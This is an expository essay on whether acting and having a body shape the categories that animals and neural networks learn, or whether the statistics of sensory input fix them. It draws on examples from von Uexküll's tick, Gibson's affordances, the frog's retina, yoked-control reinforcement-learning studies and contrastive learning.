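# Whether action and embodiment shape learned categories beyond the effect of sensory input

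## What learned categories are and how action could shape them

Animals, people and artificial neural networks all learn to treat some things as alike and others as different. Biologists, psychologists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers disagree about where these groupings come from. One view is that behavior determines them, with a learner grouping things by what it can do with them and what happens when it does. The other view is that they follow the statistics of sensory input, meaning how often sensory patterns occur and which ones occur together or in sequence. If the second view is right, a network that only receives images should form much the same groupings as one that acts.

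*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that controls a realistic simulated rodent body in four tasks: crawling out of a valley, jumping over gaps, tapping an orb twice with the right pause between taps, and finding orbs in a maze. The rodent's movements determine which images the network receives, and success is rewarded. Other networks with the same visual architecture learned from images generated by the rodent's movements, but they controlled no body and received no reward. Some learned to reproduce each image, and others learned to judge whether two images were consecutive. If both kinds of network were shown the same new images, the network without a body might group a gap with a patch of dark floor because the two differ by only a few pixels, while the rodent has to tell them apart to avoid falling. Or both might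 sort the images identically, because gaps and floors look different enough for any competent learner to separate them.

### Categories and similarity spaces

A category is a set of things that a learner treats as alike, as shown by how it responds to them, generalizes across them or represents them. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, defines categorization in terms of behavior, as "systematic differential interaction between an autonomous, adaptive sensorimotor system and its world". The word "adaptive" excludes things like sand, which also moves differently in different winds but does not improve its response over time.

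Harnad's simplest example is a pigeon that gets food for pecking one key when it sees a black circle and another when it sees a white one. When the trained pigeon sees shades of gray, its choices shift smoothly, reaching chance midway. If the experiment uses green and blue instead, the choices flip much more abruptly near the midpoint, because color vision already divides that range. We therefore learn more about a category from how the pigeon responds to new cases than from its trained responses, which look the same in both experiments.

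A learner can generalize across two things and still encode them differently, just as a person who puts apples and pears in the same bowl can still tell them apart. To compare how a learner encodes two things, researchers look at its representation, the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes an input. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes this pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The distance between two points measures how differently a brain area encodes the two objects. The arrangement of all the points is the learner's similarity space. A category can appear there as a tight cluster, but two classes can also lie on either side of a boundary without forming clusters.

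### Learning to predict and learning from reward

Both kinds of network in the rodent study start from random connection weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which should improve a quantity called the objective.

A passive predictive model is trained to predict missing or future data that it neither chose nor caused. The network receives some frames and predicts the next one, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual frame. A common measure of error is the squared difference at each pixel, summed over the image. The procedure then works backward through the network and adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. A close relative is the autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its own input. Lindsay (2020) explains in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* that an autoencoder has to pass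 the image through a layer with far fewer units than the image has pixels, which forces it to find a compact summary.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the network's output is an action. The action changes the agent's situation, and the agent then receives a new image and sometimes a reward. The agent tries actions without being told which one is correct, and training makes the behavior that brought more reward more likely. The usual objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number somewhat below 1 that discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one.

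A single system can be trained both by reward and to predict. DreamerV3, the system used in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), repeats three steps. The agent acts and stores what happened. A "world model" learns from the stored sequences to predict future observations and rewards. The part that chooses actions then practices in trajectories that the world model generates. The network that encodes the images learns from prediction errors, and reward affects it only as one more thing to predict. "Trained by reward" and "trained to predict" therefore describe objectives, so it helps to ask which objective shaped which part of an agent.

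### Three routes from action to categories

Action could shape categories by selecting what the learner senses. An animal that turns its head changes what its eyes receive, and a rodent that avoided the maze would have produced a set of images without mazes. Any learner trained on those images, active or passive, would have received input with different statistics. Both sides can accept this effect because it works entirely through sensory input.

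Action could also supply signals that the senses do not. When an animal moves, its nervous system sends a copy of the motor command, called the efference copy, to sensory areas. The idea dates from 1950. *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts how Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt started from the reflex by which a fly turns to follow a moving scene. When the fly turns voluntarily, the scene also sweeps across its eyes, but the reflex does not pull it back. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the visual motion. Once the fly started to move in either direction, it circled without stopping. The reversal should have made no difference if the fly simply switched the reflex off while moving. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed instead that the fly subtracts the motion its command should produce from the motion it sees, and that this subtraction goes wrong when the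 head is reversed.

Such signals can place nearly identical sounds in two categories, self-produced and external, where the senses alone would place them in one. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes experiments in which people say a syllable such as "ah" and later hear the recording. The auditory cortex responds less while they talk than while they listen. It also responds less when speakers hear their voice normally than when experimenters distort it as they speak, so the reduction seems to depend on a match with the expected sound.

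*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that worlds in which the same actions have different effects can produce exactly the same set of still images, so a learner cannot tell them apart from those images alone. The paper's example is an agent that can change its color. In one world, repeated forward steps take it from red to green to blue and back to red. In another, they take it from red to blue to green and back to red. Video would not help either if the agent stepped forward and backward equally often, because the same color changes would then occur in both worlds. A learner can tell the worlds apart if it has the image before each action, the action itself, and the image after it.

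However, the theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a learner needs information about actions, but those actions can be someone else's, since a learner can study such triples without acting. Both worlds also contain the same three colors, so the snapshots leave open how the colors relate, but not which colors there are to distinguish.

The remaining route by which action could shape categories is the objective, which determines how much each mistake matters. A model that predicts pixels is penalized for errors in proportion to the number of pixels they affect, so a large patch of sky counts more than the thin dark line that marks a gap, even though the line matters more to the rodent. Jakob von Uexküll's Umwelt (the world as a given species senses and acts in it) and James Gibson's affordances (what a thing offers a particular animal to do) both rely on this route.

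Harnad argues that feedback is unavoidable because the same things can be sorted in many ways, and the input does not determine which way is right. Newborn chicks can be sorted by sex or by species, and a table is also furniture, hardwood and a piece of handiwork. Learning to sex chicks takes years of trial and error under expert correction. But Harnad grants that where the differences are large, as between boomerangs and people, a learner can find the groups through exposure alone. How much feedback matters would then depend on how distinct the things are.

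Feedback does not require a body, though, since a network can have its errors corrected while it learns to label the sex of chicks from photographs. Evidence that the objective changes categories is therefore not evidence that acting does, unless errors have consequences that only an acting agent would face.

### What a yoked control can isolate

Selection works through sensory input, so the dispute is about the signals and the objective. Testing their effects requires giving learners the same input. The standard method is the yoked control, a learner that receives the input produced by another learner's actions but does not act itself. Richard Held and Alan Hein used this design in 1963 with pairs of kittens, where one kitten walked and the other rode along. If the two learners differ after training, the statistics of what they sensed during training cannot be the reason.

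They may still differ in several respects at once. With artificial networks an experimenter can change one at a time, as in this series of learners that all train on the same images:

| Learner | Has a record of the actions | Chooses the actions | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | yes | yes | reward |
| Yoked RL agent | yes | no | reward |
| Predictor given the actions | yes | no | prediction |
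| Passive predictive model | no | no | prediction |

Each row differs from the one above it in one way. The rodent study compares the top row with the bottom one, so a difference between those networks could come from any of the three changes. The inputs were also less closely matched than in a strict yoked design. The networks trained on the same family of images but not in the same frame-by-frame order, and the rodent's controller also had information about its own body.

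Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the step between the top two rows with an experiment explicitly modelled on Held and Hein's. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights learned Atari games from the same batches of data in the same order, including the actions and rewards, but only one of them played. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been sufficient for the active one. After long training, the two networks rated different actions as best in more than 75 percent of situations, on average.

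The details suggest that the passive network does worse because of gaps in its data, not because acting builds better categories. The active player rarely tries moves it rates poorly, so the shared data contain little about them, and the passive network sometimes overrates them. When the active player overrates a move, it tries the move and the result corrects its estimate. The passive network can't test its estimates this way, and when the experimenters let it play for evaluation, it reaches situations that the data hardly cover. Ostrovski and colleagues found that letting it generate 10 to 20 percent of its own training data shrank the gap substantially, and an even mixture removed it.

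Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with DreamerV3 across 31 tasks. In a simple maze, the places the active agent passed through on its final run had a median of 650 visits in the stored data, compared with 37 for the places the yoked agent passed through. Additional interaction equal to 6 percent of the stored data was enough to recover the active agent's performance.

So yoking gives both learners the same training data, but they can still meet different situations when each is tested under its own control. Selection again explains part of the passive agent's difficulty, because the data suited the other agent's mistakes. But when Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network every layer except the last from the active network, and let it learn only the last, it did as well as the active network. This suggests that the difficulty arises in the layers that group situations together,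 though they did not measure the groupings. A test of categories has to present both learners with the same items and compare how they encode them.

### Comparing two similarity spaces

Encodings are hard to compare directly because unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in another, let alone in a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced in *Representational similarity analysis*, compares distances between activity patterns instead. The researcher shows each system the same items, records the activity patterns, and computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of items. The researcher then correlates the systems' lists of distances.

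Take three items and three networks:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| cat and car | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| dog and car | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Researchers often use a rank correlation, which compares the order of the distances and ignores their sizes, because different systems may use different scales. Networks A and B both rank the pairs 1, 2, 3, so their correlation is 1, even though every distance in B is twice as large. Network C puts the dog beside the car and the cat far from both, so it ranks the pairs 3, 2, 1. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. For A and C this gives 1 − (6 × 8)/(3 × 8) = −1. A real study needs far more than three pairs. Lindsay and colleagues used 2,048 images, which make about 2.1 million pairs.

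Despite their correlation of −1, A and C both keep all three items apart, so either could support a different response to each. They differ only in how they space the items. Two networks can also correlate perfectly when one of them barely separates two of the items. For example, a network with distances 0.01, 4 and 4.01 would have a rank correlation of 1 with A, although a little noise would make its cat and dog indistinguishable. Kriegeskorte and Kievit therefore treat RSA as a complement to classifier analysis, which tests whether two classes can be told apart from the activity at all.

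Spacing can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by the inverse of Q leaves the output unchanged. But if Q stretches some directions more than others, the distances in the hidden layer change, and RSA gives a different similarity space for the same input-output behavior. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activity until it resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing how the network classified any of the training images.

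Networks do not usually learn arbitrary similarity structures like the elephant, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason. If a solution tolerates noise in its own weights, the training data uniquely determine its similarity space, and RSA does track function among solutions of the same noise-tolerant type. Without such a constraint, RSA can mislead badly. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, report that two networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even, over two sets of features, can look less like each other than like a network that computes something much simpler.

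Duplicating features has a similar effect. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point out that two networks with the same features but different numbers of copies of each can have arbitrarily different distances. They also show that several procedures can remove this redundancy and leave a core geometry that reflects the task. A low correlation between the raw distances in an acting agent and those in a passive predictive model could therefore mean that the two group things differently, or only that one has more copies of the same features.

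## The view that behavior fixes an animal's categories

In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) argues that behavior fixes an animal's categories. He bases his argument on the tick, which does very little. He follows a female from mating to death and asks what she responds to at each step.

### Von Uexküll's tick

After mating, the female tick climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her upward. She waits until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. The smell makes her drop. If she lands in fur, the touch of the hairs makes her run about. When she reaches a bare patch, its warmth makes her bore in and fill herself with blood. If she lands on something cold, she has missed her prey and climbs back up. After this one meal she falls to the ground, lays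 her eggs and dies.

Each act changes what the tick senses next. Her fall replaces the smell with the touch of hair, and her running then brings her to warm skin. Von Uexküll called this kind of loop a functional cycle.

Nothing else about the mammal makes a difference to the tick, including its shape, color, sounds and species. Judged by her responses, a mouse, a dog and a hiker belong to one category. The category can also include things that are not mammals. When experimenters offered ticks fluids other than blood behind an artificial membrane, the ticks drank any fluid of the right temperature, and von Uexküll concluded that they have no sense of taste.

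An animal's Umwelt consists of what it perceives and what it does. *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, a later translation of von Uexküll's 1934 book, compares the waiting tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, because butyric acid is the only thing around the tick that matters to it.

Biologists now know that the tick is more complicated than a fixed chain of three cues, each triggering one act. In The Transmitter's *The secret sensory world of ticks*, Carola Städele, who studies tick senses in Göttingen, says that ticks certainly have receptors for smell, touch, heat and taste. When she exposed ticks to carbon dioxide, which mammals breathe out, they stayed where they were and waved their forelegs, which carry the organ of smell, instead of starting to walk or climb. The waving stirs the air and brings more odors to the organ, so the tick acts in order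 to sense more. But the argument needs only that the tick's cues leave out most of what distinguishes a mouse from a dog, and that would still be true of a longer list.

Von Uexküll's hermit crab may be a better example, because a sea anemone changes category for the crab while its appearance stays the same. A crab that has lost the anemones from its shell puts the anemone there as protection against squid. A crab without a shell tries to crawl into it, and a starving crab eats it. Von Uexküll concluded from such cases that an animal can distinguish as many objects as it can carry out actions. A single-celled paramecium, which responds in one way to whatever it bumps into, would live in a world with only one kind of thing, obstacles.

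The crab example does not quite support this conclusion. According to von Uexküll, any object of about the right size with a cylindrical or conical outline can become significant to a hermit crab. Hunger might change how the crab's brain encodes the anemone, or it might leave the encoding unchanged and affect only what the crab does with the anemone, in which case the crab would have one visual category with three uses.

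### Gibson's affordances

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" in 1966 and gave his fullest account of it in his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of that book, defines an environment's affordances as what it offers the animal, for good or ill. A surface affords standing if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but Gibson argues that these measurements would not capture the affordance, which exists only relative to a particular animal. For example, a pond's surface can support a water bug but not a horse. If both animals group surfaces by whether they can stand on them, the pond belongs in the same category as a plank for the bug, but in the same category as a swamp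 for the horse.

Grasping shows more exactly how a body can set a category boundary. Gibson points out that a hand can grasp an object only if two opposite sides are closer together than the hand can span, so a person can pick up a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube. Suppose the person's hand spans eight inches and a monkey's spans three, and both see cubes of two, five and ten inches. The person can grasp the two smaller cubes but the monkey can grasp only the smallest, so for the monkey the five-inch cube belongs with the ten-inch one. A learner that simply grouped the cubes by size would form the person's categories instead, because the five-inch cube is closer in size to the two-inch one.

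Gibson also held that people looking at an object normally notice its affordances, meaning what they can do with it, and pick out its color or shape only when a task such as a laboratory experiment requires it. He thought infants likewise notice what a thing affords before they notice its color and form.

Gibson denied that perceiving an affordance amounts to classifying an object. A person can use a stone as a missile, paperweight, bookend or hammer without putting it in a class. Gibson was objecting to fixed classes, each with a name and a list of defining features. If a category is only a set of things that an animal treats alike, then the things a person throws still form a category, as do the things a person hammers with, and the stone belongs to both. An animal with many uses for things would then have many overlapping categories and no single way of dividing up the world.

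Gibson described an affordance as neither an objective nor a subjective property, or as both. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a recent rereading of the chapter, acknowledges that psychologists still argue about what affordances are and how they work. The examples of the pond and the cube require only that an animal's body determines which differences have consequences for it, so they do not depend on how that argument is settled.

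### The frog's retina

Von Uexküll and Gibson both argued from what animals do. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues looked for such groupings in nerve activity. A frog hunts by sight, but it will starve among food that does not move, and it will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect or a worm. Earlier researchers had tested the frog's eye mainly by switching small spots of light on and off, which Lettvin and colleagues suspected would reveal little about an eye that detects patterns. They placed a gray metal hemisphere in front of the frog, used magnets to move objects over its inner surface, and recorded from single fibers of the optic nerve.

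They found four main classes of fiber. The table's last column gives the width, in degrees, of the area in which a fiber detects things. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

| Fiber | What it responds to | What it hardly responds to | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge that moves into view, even after the edge stops | A change in the general lighting | About 2° |
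| Convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved edge, especially if it moves in jerks | A straight edge, or a patterned background that moves as a whole | Roughly 7° |
| Moving-edge detector | Any edge in motion, and a faster one more strongly | An edge that stays still | About 12° |
| Dimming detector | Sudden darkening, or a large dark object passing through | An increase in light, which silences it | About 15° |

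The convexity detectors attracted the most attention. Lettvin and colleagues waved a color photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the frog's eye, and a convexity detector fiber did not respond. The fiber responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers".

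"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" interprets its results as tuning to behavior because a frog must use vision to catch food and escape predators in both bright and dim light. All four classes of optic nerve fiber responded in much the same way when the experimenters dimmed the light about three hundredfold. The conditions that excite a convexity detector also resemble those under which a frog strikes. The sorting takes place in the eye, so the frog's brain receives signals about edges, small moving objects and shadows instead of a point-by-point copy of the image.

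This is good evidence that an animal's first stages of vision can favor what it needs, but weaker evidence that behavior is the reason. Only one of the four classes of fiber closely matches a particular behavior. Others respond to contrast or moving edges, which would be useful to almost any animal that sees. Lettvin and colleagues did not compare frogs that hunted in different ways or measure how often small dark objects move across a frog's view. If such objects are common and easy to separate from their background, a system tuned only to the statistics of its input might develop a similar detector.

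### O'Connor's evolutionary game

The frog's fibers suit its needs, but that does not explain how needs could shape a nervous system. Von Uexküll rejected Darwinian biology, so he could not appeal to natural selection. *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor, 2014) provides a mechanism, modeled as a game.

The game is based on one that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A state of the world, such as the ripeness of an apple, occurs at random. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver, who observes only the signal, chooses an act. Both get the same payoff, so they have no reason to deceive each other. Lewis treated each act as either right or wrong for the state. O'Connor uses a version that Gerhard Jäger introduced in 2007, in which a nearly right act still earns something. The payoff falls as the actual state gets further from the state that the act would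 suit perfectly.

O'Connor treats the sender and receiver as parts of one organism. The state is something in the world that affects the senses, the act is the organism's response, and the signal is whatever connects the two, including the organism's perceptual experience. All states that produce the same signal form a category. There are fewer signals than states, so the organism has to group some states together.

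Suppose the states lie on a line and there are two signals. The receiver answers one signal with an act suited to state a₁ and the other with an act suited to state a₂. In any state, the act suited to the nearer of a₁ and a₂ has the higher payoff, so the sender does best to put the boundary between the two categories at the midpoint, (a₁ + a₂)/2. The receiver does best to answer each signal with the act that has the highest average payoff over the states in that signal's category. The sender's division is a Voronoi tessellation, which groups every point with the nearest of several chosen points. The same reasoning applies in two or more dimensions.

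O'Connor models evolution with the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common in a population. Jäger showed that in the stable outcomes, those a population returns to after a small disturbance, the sender's categories form such a tessellation. However, O'Connor reports that Elliott Wagner found games in which populations can stay near other arrangements, although this is less likely when there are many states. Related games can also leave a population with stable strategies that are not the best available, so the model predicts categories that work well but may not be the best.

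In a Voronoi tessellation, any state on a straight line between two members of a category is also a member. O'Connor argues that distance in the game represents only payoff, so this property does not show that evolved categories must group things that are really alike. We could describe the whole game without geometry, as a list of states, a list of acts and a payoff for every pair. If the same acts earn the same payoffs in two states, those states are the same point in the model, even if they are physically very different.

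The structure of the world still matters, because it affects the payoffs. In O'Connor's example, a vervet monkey sees a leopard either 20 or 21 feet away. The two situations are physically almost the same, so the same response suits both, and categories based on payoff will group them together. Such categories can also group things that differ physically. If the same escape route works against leopards and human hunters, the vervet doesn't need separate categories for them. Similarly, in color vision, surfaces that reflect light in nearly the same way look alike to us, but so do some surfaces that reflect it quite differently.

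How often each state occurs also affects the categories. They come out nearly equal in size only when all states are equally common and the payoffs follow the same rule everywhere, which O'Connor says is never true in reality. We can write the organism's average payoff as the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × w(s) × f(s), where p(s) is how often the state occurs, w(s) is how much is at stake in it, and f(s) is how well the chosen act suits it. Because p and w enter only as a product, doubling how often a state occurs has the same effect on the best categories as doubling the stakes. If an animal makes fine distinctions in one region and coarse ones elsewhere, we cannot tell from the boundaries alone whether that region is common or important. Input statistics therefore help set the boundaries even in a model where only payoff drives evolution.

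### The strong claim and the weak claim

Some of these arguments support the strong claim that behavior alone fixes an animal's categories. Others support the weaker claim that sensory input allows many groupings and behavior selects among them.

Von Uexküll comes closest to the strong claim when he says that an animal distinguishes as many objects as it can carry out actions, but he also required the object to have properties that the animal can sense. More recently, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has taken a position near the strong end. He argues that evolution selects for fitness, not accuracy, and that perceptual categories do not track the structure of the world. Hoffman and two colleagues supported this with models of competition in which inaccurate categories can beat accurate ones. O'Connor replies that the conclusion also requires assuming that the structure of the world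 has little to do with the structure of the payoffs. That assumption is hard to accept, because a leopard at 20 feet and a leopard at 21 feet call for nearly the same response.

O'Connor holds the weak claim. Gibson's theory fits it too, as does Harnad's argument that feedback selects among the many ways to sort the same things. The frog's retina also fits the weak claim better, since its fibers respond to patterns of light that are there for any eye to detect.

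Taken literally, the strong claim can't be right. If two mammals smell and feel the same to a tick, it cannot treat them differently, even if doing so would benefit it. The tick can wave its forelegs to collect more odor, but this changes its categories by changing its sensory input, an effect both sides accept. A more careful version of the claim is that when an animal's senses can tell two things apart, only the consequences of action decide whether it groups them. O'Connor's model counts against this version too, because in the model the frequency of states also moves the category boundaries.

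If the weak claim is right, an artificial network trained by reward to act and a passive predictive network should form the same categories wherever similar things require similar acts, which may be most of the time. They should differ where the acting network can treat unlike things alike without doing worse, as the vervet can with leopards and hunters, and where a small visible difference requires a different act, as with the thin dark line that marks a gap for the simulated rodent. How often they differ will depend on how many different things the acting network has to do.

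### Information in the light

Gibson's own theory provides an argument for the other side. He held that the optic array, the pattern of light that reaches a point of observation from all directions, already contains the information an animal needs to perceive affordances. According to Gibson, the light specifies the size that makes an object graspable, so a child does not have to learn it by connecting what it sees with what it touches. Ripples identify water, and the rapid expansion of a surface's image shows that a collision is about to happen. In *The Meaningful Environment*, an earlier chapter of the 1979 book, Gibson says that animals can discover the meanings of things in their environment and do not have to impose them. He also rejected the idea, close to von Uexküll's description of the Umwelt, that each species lives in a private world. He thought that all animals live in one world,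 which existed before they did.

If Gibson is right that light carries information about affordances, a network that only receives images could in principle learn about them without ever acting. This is a serious objection to the view that action is needed to obtain that information.

It is less of a problem for the weak claim. The light from a cube may specify its size, but the monkey's category also depends on its hand. Pictures of cubes alone would give a learner no reason to draw a boundary at three inches instead of eight. Videos of monkeys reaching for cubes would help, because some reaches would succeed and others would fail. A passive model trained on such videos could find the monkey's boundary, just as a learner can distinguish the two color-changing worlds of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues by studying someone else's actions. The model would also have access to the boundary for human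 hands and to countless other regularities that matter to neither species. The monkey's needs would still explain why it uses that particular boundary.

### Inherited tuning

The other main objection is that most of this evidence concerns species, not individuals. A tick does not learn by trial and error that butyric acid means blood, since she must climb again after a mistake and her first successful meal is her last. Lettvin and colleagues described the operations of the frog's eye as "genetically built in". They cut the optic nerve in a few frogs, and within about three months the fibers had grown back to the right places in the brain and re-formed the original four layers, one for each class of fiber. This regrowth does not rule out a role for early experience, but it makes trial and error an unlikely source of the wiring.

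O'Connor's game has the same limitation. Its replicator dynamics change how common each strategy is in a population, and no individual has to learn anything. Because ancestors that grouped things badly left fewer descendants, an animal could be born with categories that suit its behavior even if its own actions did nothing to shape them.

O'Connor's *Evolving to Generalize* extends the same kind of game to learning. An animal generalizes when it applies a response learned for one stimulus to another that looks or sounds similar. O'Connor argues that this can outperform other strategies when similar states have similar payoffs, which would explain why so many animals do it. But the argument assumes that animals already perceive some stimuli as similar, and leaves open whether an animal's own actions change which stimuli it perceives that way.

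Von Uexküll describes one category that an individual animal learned. A trainer taught a dog to jump onto a chair at the word "chair", then took the chair away and repeated the command. The dog jumped onto boxes, shelves and overturned footstools, so it seems to have learned a category of things a dog can sit on, including many that no person would call a chair. However, most of these objects have a visible raised surface, so the dog might have grouped them by appearance. To find out whether jumping mattered, the trainer would have needed a second dog that saw the same furniture from the same positions without climbing on it.

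## The view that the statistics of sensory input fix categories

Von Uexküll's dog may have grouped chairs and footstools by appearance alone, and researchers who trace categories to the statistics of sensory input think categories normally form this way. They start with the narrower question of why cells in the visual system respond to the patterns they do.

### Efficient coding

The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow at first gave a similar answer to Lettvin and colleagues, describing some cells in the frog's retina as "fly detectors" in 1953, six years before they wrote of "bug perceivers". In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformation of Sensory Messages* (1961), he still allowed that sensory pathways might respond to "passwords", patterns with a special significance for the animal. But he mostly discussed another proposal, now called efficient coding, that these pathways recode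 the incoming signal to reduce repetition.

Neighboring points in natural images usually have almost the same brightness, so the signal in one nerve fiber largely predicts the signal in the fiber beside it. A code that transmits only what neighboring signals do not predict can carry the same information with fewer impulses. This redundancy depends on the images an animal sees, not on how it responds to them. Two species in the same surroundings should therefore develop similar codes, even if one hunts and the other grazes.

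Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned a version of this idea into a working model in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996). They cut small patches out of photographs of natural scenes. The model rebuilds each patch as a weighted sum of features, a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a small image and each a is the strength with which the patch uses it. Learning reduces a cost with two parts:

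(squared difference between the patch and the sum) + λ × (penalty on the strengths)

The penalty is low when most strengths are close to zero, and λ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. The model first holds the features fixed and finds the strengths that minimize the sum of the reconstruction error and the weighted penalty for each patch. It then changes the features slightly so that the same strengths would rebuild the patches better on average, and repeats both steps.

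A toy example shows how the images determine which features the model learns. Suppose each patch has four pixels, the model has room for four features, and the penalty is the sum of the features' absolute strengths. One possible set has a separate feature for each pixel. The alternative set has one feature that covers all four pixels at half brightness and three that combine the pixels in light-and-dark patterns. A bright line across all four pixels has a penalty of 4 with the single-pixel features, because all four must be at strength 1. Its penalty is only 2 with the alternative set, because one feature at strength 2 reproduces the line. A single bright dot has a penalty of 1 with the single-pixel features and 2 with the alternative set, which has to combine all four features at strength one-half. If a fraction p of patches contain lines and the rest contain dots, the average penalty is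 1 + 3p with the single-pixel features and always 2 with the alternative set. The alternative set has the lower average penalty once lines make up more than a third of the patches.

Natural scenes are full of edges. After training on these scenes, Olshausen and Field's model had features that were mostly oriented edges and bars, each confined to a small area and a narrow range of sizes. The simple cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the primary visual cortex respond to much the same patterns. The model had an objective during training, but it had no labels, rewards or behavior.

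This explains the frog's contrast detectors well, but its convexity detectors less clearly. An edge is also very different from a category like birds or chairs.

### Correlated attributes

The step from features to categories relies on the fact that attributes do not occur in all possible combinations, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch stressed in *Principles of Categorization* (1978). Creatures with feathers usually have wings, and creatures with fur usually don't. Suppose animals varied only in whether they had fur or feathers, wings or no wings, and teeth or a beak. If all eight combinations were equally common, knowing an animal's covering would not help us predict whether it had teeth or a beak. If the only two combinations were feathers with wings and a beak, and fur with teeth and no wings, sorting by any one attribute would give the same two groups, and feathers would be enough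 to predict a beak.

This is why one grouping can serve many purposes. The same two groups would work well for both a hunter who needs to know whether an animal can fly away and a network trained to fill in the hidden part of a picture. Different objectives could then lead to the same categories, even if each learner kept only the distinctions its own objective required.

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues looked for clusters of attributes by asking people to list the attributes of everyday things. People listed few attributes shared by all furniture, many shared by all chairs, and hardly any more for kitchen chairs. The researchers also asked people to describe the movements they make when using each thing, and found the same pattern. People sit down on most chairs in much the same way, but they don't use all furniture with any one movement. Appearance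 and use are correlated in everyday objects, so it is hard to tell which formed the category. Rosch thought that the attributes people perceive depend partly on their needs.

The account does not easily explain categories in which the attribute that matters is poorly correlated with the others. An edible mushroom and a deadly one can have the same color, shape and habitat. A learner that only looks might register a slight difference between them, but it has no particular reason to put them in separate categories.

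### Grouping images without labels

A network can find such correlations in images through contrastive learning. It receives pairs of images. In some pairs, called positive, the two images occurred close together in time, and the other pairs are random. The network learns to tell positive pairs from random ones using only the similarity between its representations of the two images. To do this well, it has to give similar representations to images that tend to occur together.

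*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) works out the end result of this process under idealized conditions. The best possible network gives images a and b the similarity log[P(a | b)/P(a)], plus a constant, where P(a) is how often image a occurs overall and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near image b. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is positive if the two images occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative if less often.

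For example, a network might see four equally common images: a cat from the front and from the side, and a car from the front and from the side. If the image near a view of the cat is also a view of the cat 90 percent of the time, split evenly between front and side, and the same holds for the car, then P(a | b) is 0.45 for views of the same thing and 0.05 for views of different things, while P(a) is always 0.25. The similarity, log(P(a | b) / P(a)), is therefore log 1.8, or about 0.59, for views of the same thing and log 0.2, or about −1.61, for views of different things. The network groups the two views of the cat, however different their pixels, without a label for cats or any action to perform on them. Prediction can have a similar effect. If two images lead to the same range of futures, separating them does not help a network predict what comes next.

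However, someone has to decide which pairs count as positive. For still photographs, engineers often make a positive pair by cropping one photograph twice and altering the colors, which teaches the network to discount position and color. Their choice helps determine which differences matter to the categories, a role von Uexküll gives to the consequences of action. With ordinary video, the pairs depend on the world and on how the person holding the camera moved.

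Huh and colleagues also applied the principle to color. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that lay within four pixels of each other in small photographs, counted which colors occurred together, and arranged the colors so that those that often co-occurred were close. The arrangement resembled a standard color space designed to match the differences people perceive. So did arrangements based on two language models' representations of 20 color words. The result is striking because the method involved no task, but cameras record color in three channels chosen to suit human eyes, so the photographs already reflected part of how humans perceive color.

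### The match to visual cortex

Infants see a great deal before anyone labels it for them, so a network that learns without labels is a more plausible model of their vision than one that needs a million labeled photographs. *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) compared both kinds of network with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a weighted combination of a network's units to the neuron's responses to some images, then tested how well it predicted the responses to new images. Contrastive networks, which learn without labels, did as well as or better than the best networks trained with labels. Networks trained to reproduce their input did considerably worse, so the choice of objective mattered even without labels or rewards.

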